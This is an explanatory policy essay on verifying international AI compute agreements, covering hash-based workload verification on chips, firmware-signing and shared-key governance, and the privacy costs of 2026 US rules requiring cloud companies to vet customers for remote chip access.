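Supporters of workload verification often want it to do more than prevent smuggling. For example, the United States and China might agree not to train models above a certain size until outside experts had tested them for dangerous abilities. Satellites could photograph the data centres, but the pictures would not show whether the machines inside were training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Either government might then break the agreement because it suspected the other of cheating.

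In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A cheat would have to defeat several at once. They cautioned that the system would need safeguards against abuse and concentrated power, and that much of the technology had yet to be built or tested under attack.

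CNAS argues that putting some of the checking in hardware could protect privacy. If AI becomes dangerous enough, governments may respond with intrusive monitoring of everyone who uses it. A chip that could prove one narrow fact might satisfy them with less intrusion. The argument is persuasive if the alternative is intrusive monitoring, but a government could adopt both.

A treaty would also raise surveillance concerns for Americans. The Chip Security Act applies to exported chips, but China would be very unlikely to accept an agreement to inspect only Chinese data centres. The checks would have to cover American laboratories too, including those that serve the public.

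### One design, step by step

Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed an early design for checking what AI chips compute in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The design is meant to let an inspector confirm that nobody has secretly trained a model above an agreed size, without receiving the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

1. From time to time, the chip's firmware computes a hash of the weights in its memory and stores it on the chip. A hash is a short digital fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing one weight produces a completely different hash, and there is no practical way to work backwards from the hash to the weights.
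2. The owner keeps a record of each large training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at intervals.
3. An inspector collects hashes from a random sample of chips, and the owner matches each one to a training run that the owner has declared.
4. A computer that both sides trust repeats short stretches of the training and checks that the results agree with the saved weights.
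5. The inspector learns whether the declared runs obeyed the rules.

The information would be divided as follows:

| Information | Where it stays | What the inspector receives |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | With the owner | A hash |
| Training data and settings | With the owner, except for samples on the trusted computer | The result of the check |
| Size of the training run | In the owner's records | The total, or only whether it was under the limit |
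| Time of each hash | On the chip | The time and the chip's identity |
| Questions from the public and the model's answers | In the chip's memory while it works | Nothing |

Sampling keeps the inspections manageable. If a secret run produced 1% of the stored hashes and the inspector checked 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Inspection works only if the inspector knows about all the large groups of chips, which is why Shavit's design also tracks chips from the factory. The chip registries that supporters want for export enforcement would help with this, so the two kinds of monitoring would reinforce each other.

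In step 4, repeating the same calculation may give slightly different results, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently. The inspector therefore has to allow for small discrepancies, and a cheat can try to exploit that allowance.

### What the records could still expose

Even in a well-designed record, the times of the hashes could show when a laboratory began a large training run and how many chips it used. A competitor might use this to guess when the laboratory's next product would appear. If the hash stays the same for weeks, the chip is probably running a finished model, not training one. An inspector could hash an openly published model and look for matches to find out who was using it. Combining the weights with a random number before hashing them would prevent the last two inferences, as long as the owner kept the number until an inspection.

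Cruder records, such as a copy of a chip's memory, would expose far more. The copy could contain an unpublished drug design, a company's trading strategy or the secret that makes one laboratory's models better than another's. When the chip is serving the public, its memory also contains users' questions, which can reveal their illnesses, debts and opinions of the government.

The risk to privacy therefore depends largely on the rule that the inspector is enforcing. Enforcing a limit on the size of training runs requires only a total of the computation used, which can be kept separate from anyone's conversations. To enforce a rule against using AI to plan a biological attack or organise an unlawful protest, a mechanism in the chip would have to read people's questions, even if it reported only the suspicious ones. That would be much closer to the scanning of people's phones that Abelson and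 colleagues criticised in 2021.

### Who signs the next update

Cryptography can convincingly address some of these fears. It can keep weights secret from an inspector, prevent an owner from altering a record unnoticed, and show that a chip is running a particular version of its firmware. CNAS points to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that could let an outsider verify how a chip is used without secretly watching the user or stealing the model.

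A valid signature on a chip's firmware does not show that the rule in the firmware is a good one. In Shavit's design, the weights stay private because the chip stores a hash instead of the weights themselves, and a later update could change that. An update could also lower the permitted size of a training run or stop particular owners' chips from working. Whoever holds the key that signs firmware can validly sign any of these updates. Today that is normally the manufacturer, and a government could try to compel its help, as the FBI did with Apple in 2016.

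Publishing the code would let outsiders see what an update does. They would also need a way to confirm that the published code produces the exact firmware on the chip, and that the chip has no second key or hidden circuit. Buyers of Crypto AG's cipher machines could have read an accurate manual and still received a weakened machine.

### Control shared among several parties

The 2025 proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which include region locking, try to address the signing problem directly. They would put a second, auditable processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to check the chip's work against a set of rules. The design would be open source, and several parties would have to approve any change to the rules.

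Suppose five parties each hold a signing key and the chip accepts an update only if four of them sign it. The parties might be the American and Chinese governments, the European Union, the manufacturer and an independent technical body. The American government could not then change the rules alone, and any two parties could block a change.

Shared control would let two parties block an urgent security fix, perhaps because one of them was exploiting the flaw. The parties could require fewer signatures for fixes than for new rules, but the chip could not tell a fix from a new rule, so people would have to read the code and decide.

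The effect also depends on what happens when the parties disagree. Requiring four signatures to stop a chip protects its owner, but requiring four to renew a usage licence lets any two parties shut the chip down by not signing. An arrangement meant to restrain governments could therefore let two of them disable other people's computers. Long licences, or licences that renew automatically unless several parties object, would reduce that danger but give a smuggler more time to use the chip.

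Sharing keys among governments mainly protects the governments from one another. It protects citizens less when the governments want the same information, such as who is training models without permission. A key-holder who represented users, or a court with power over the key-holders, would protect citizens better in that case.

### Watching customers through cloud companies

Governments can also regulate the companies that rent out the chips, without changing the chips themselves. Those companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they have to send bills.

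American export rules poorly covered remote access to chips until late 2026. A Chinese company that could not lawfully import an advanced chip could often rent one in another country. In January 2026, BIS did not count cloud computing services as exports, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The House voted 369 to 22 that month to give BIS power over remote access. FDD Action (2026), which supported the bill, argued that entities controlled by the Chinese Communist Party had already used American chips remotely. It wanted cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks, as banks do to verify their clients' identities.

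McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported on new Commerce Department restrictions amid suspicion that Megaspeed, a data-centre company with an office in Singapore, was selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the interim rule that took effect on 19 November, requires an export licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, including China. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it later starts providing such access. One that was doing so before the rule has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a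 licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A student in Shanghai who rents one chip for an afternoon is far below the threshold. But the limit applies to the total across a data centre, or across several that share their work, so an operator may have to count many smaller corporate customers together. To do that, it has to know who they are and who owns them. The rule calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including indirect ownership.

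Shepardson and Freifeld report that McGuire sees a licence requirement in the December defence bill. That requirement would be more permanent than an interim rule, which BIS can withdraw, because BIS could not drop a requirement that Congress had written into law. The definition in U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, as the House passed it, is also broad, covering access over a network by any "foreign person", including access that results from negligence. It would let BIS extend the requirement well beyond Chinese companies, though not every foreigner would necessarily need a licence.

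In June 2026, Representative Brian Mast offered a separate amendment, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, that would have exempted trusted American companies from some export licences if they met know-your-customer standards and proved it every year. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of such a company. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes another bill that would require the Commerce Department to certify, before licensing some chip exports, that the exports would not help unauthorised parties gain remote access.

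### Which collects more about people?

Customer checks generally collect more personal data than a chip feature would. A January 2024 Commerce Department proposal, for example, would have made American cloud companies record each foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, e-mail address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. By contrast, a usage licence needs a chip's identity and an allowance, a connection limit need not report anything, and Shavit's hashes do not contain anyone's name.

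Much of the customer data already exists, since cloud companies need names and payment details to do business. The additional intrusion comes from verifying the data, tracing the owners, keeping the data for officials and combining it with other records. American officials can often obtain ordinary business records without a warrant, under older rulings that *Carpenter* left largely in place.

Such a system can become large, as it has in banking. American law has long required financial institutions to identify customers and report suspicious transactions, and they filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year. The cloud version would start much smaller, because most people who rent AI chips in quantity are acting for companies, but it would grow if officials lowered the threshold.

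Customer checks have one advantage for civil liberties, because they place a cloud company between the government and the user. The company can ask for a legal order, object to it in court and publish how many orders it receives, whereas firmware applies its rules automatically. Customers can also switch companies where several compete, but a chip's owner cannot remove its licence circuit. The cloud company offers less protection if it needs the government's permission to buy future chips.

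Chip features would not necessarily remove the need for customer checks. A limit on the size of a training run can apply to everyone, so enforcing it does not require identifying the user. But a ban on Chinese military companies requires someone to establish who the customer is, and a chip cannot determine who is behind a shell company. Burga suggests usage licences partly to enforce restrictions on particular users. The licensing body would then need the same ownership records as a cloud company, and could also switch off the chip.

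The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) discloses in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule and directed its release. Customers who trust BIS to use their records narrowly therefore have to consider who else can direct how BIS uses its powers.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. To use the exemption, a data centre has to know what its customer's chips are doing. It can take the customer's word, which could be a lie, or inspect the work, which may contain records of what millions of people read and buy. A signed proof from the chip could in principle show what it is running without revealing those records, but an official would still have to decide which programs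 count as recommenders.
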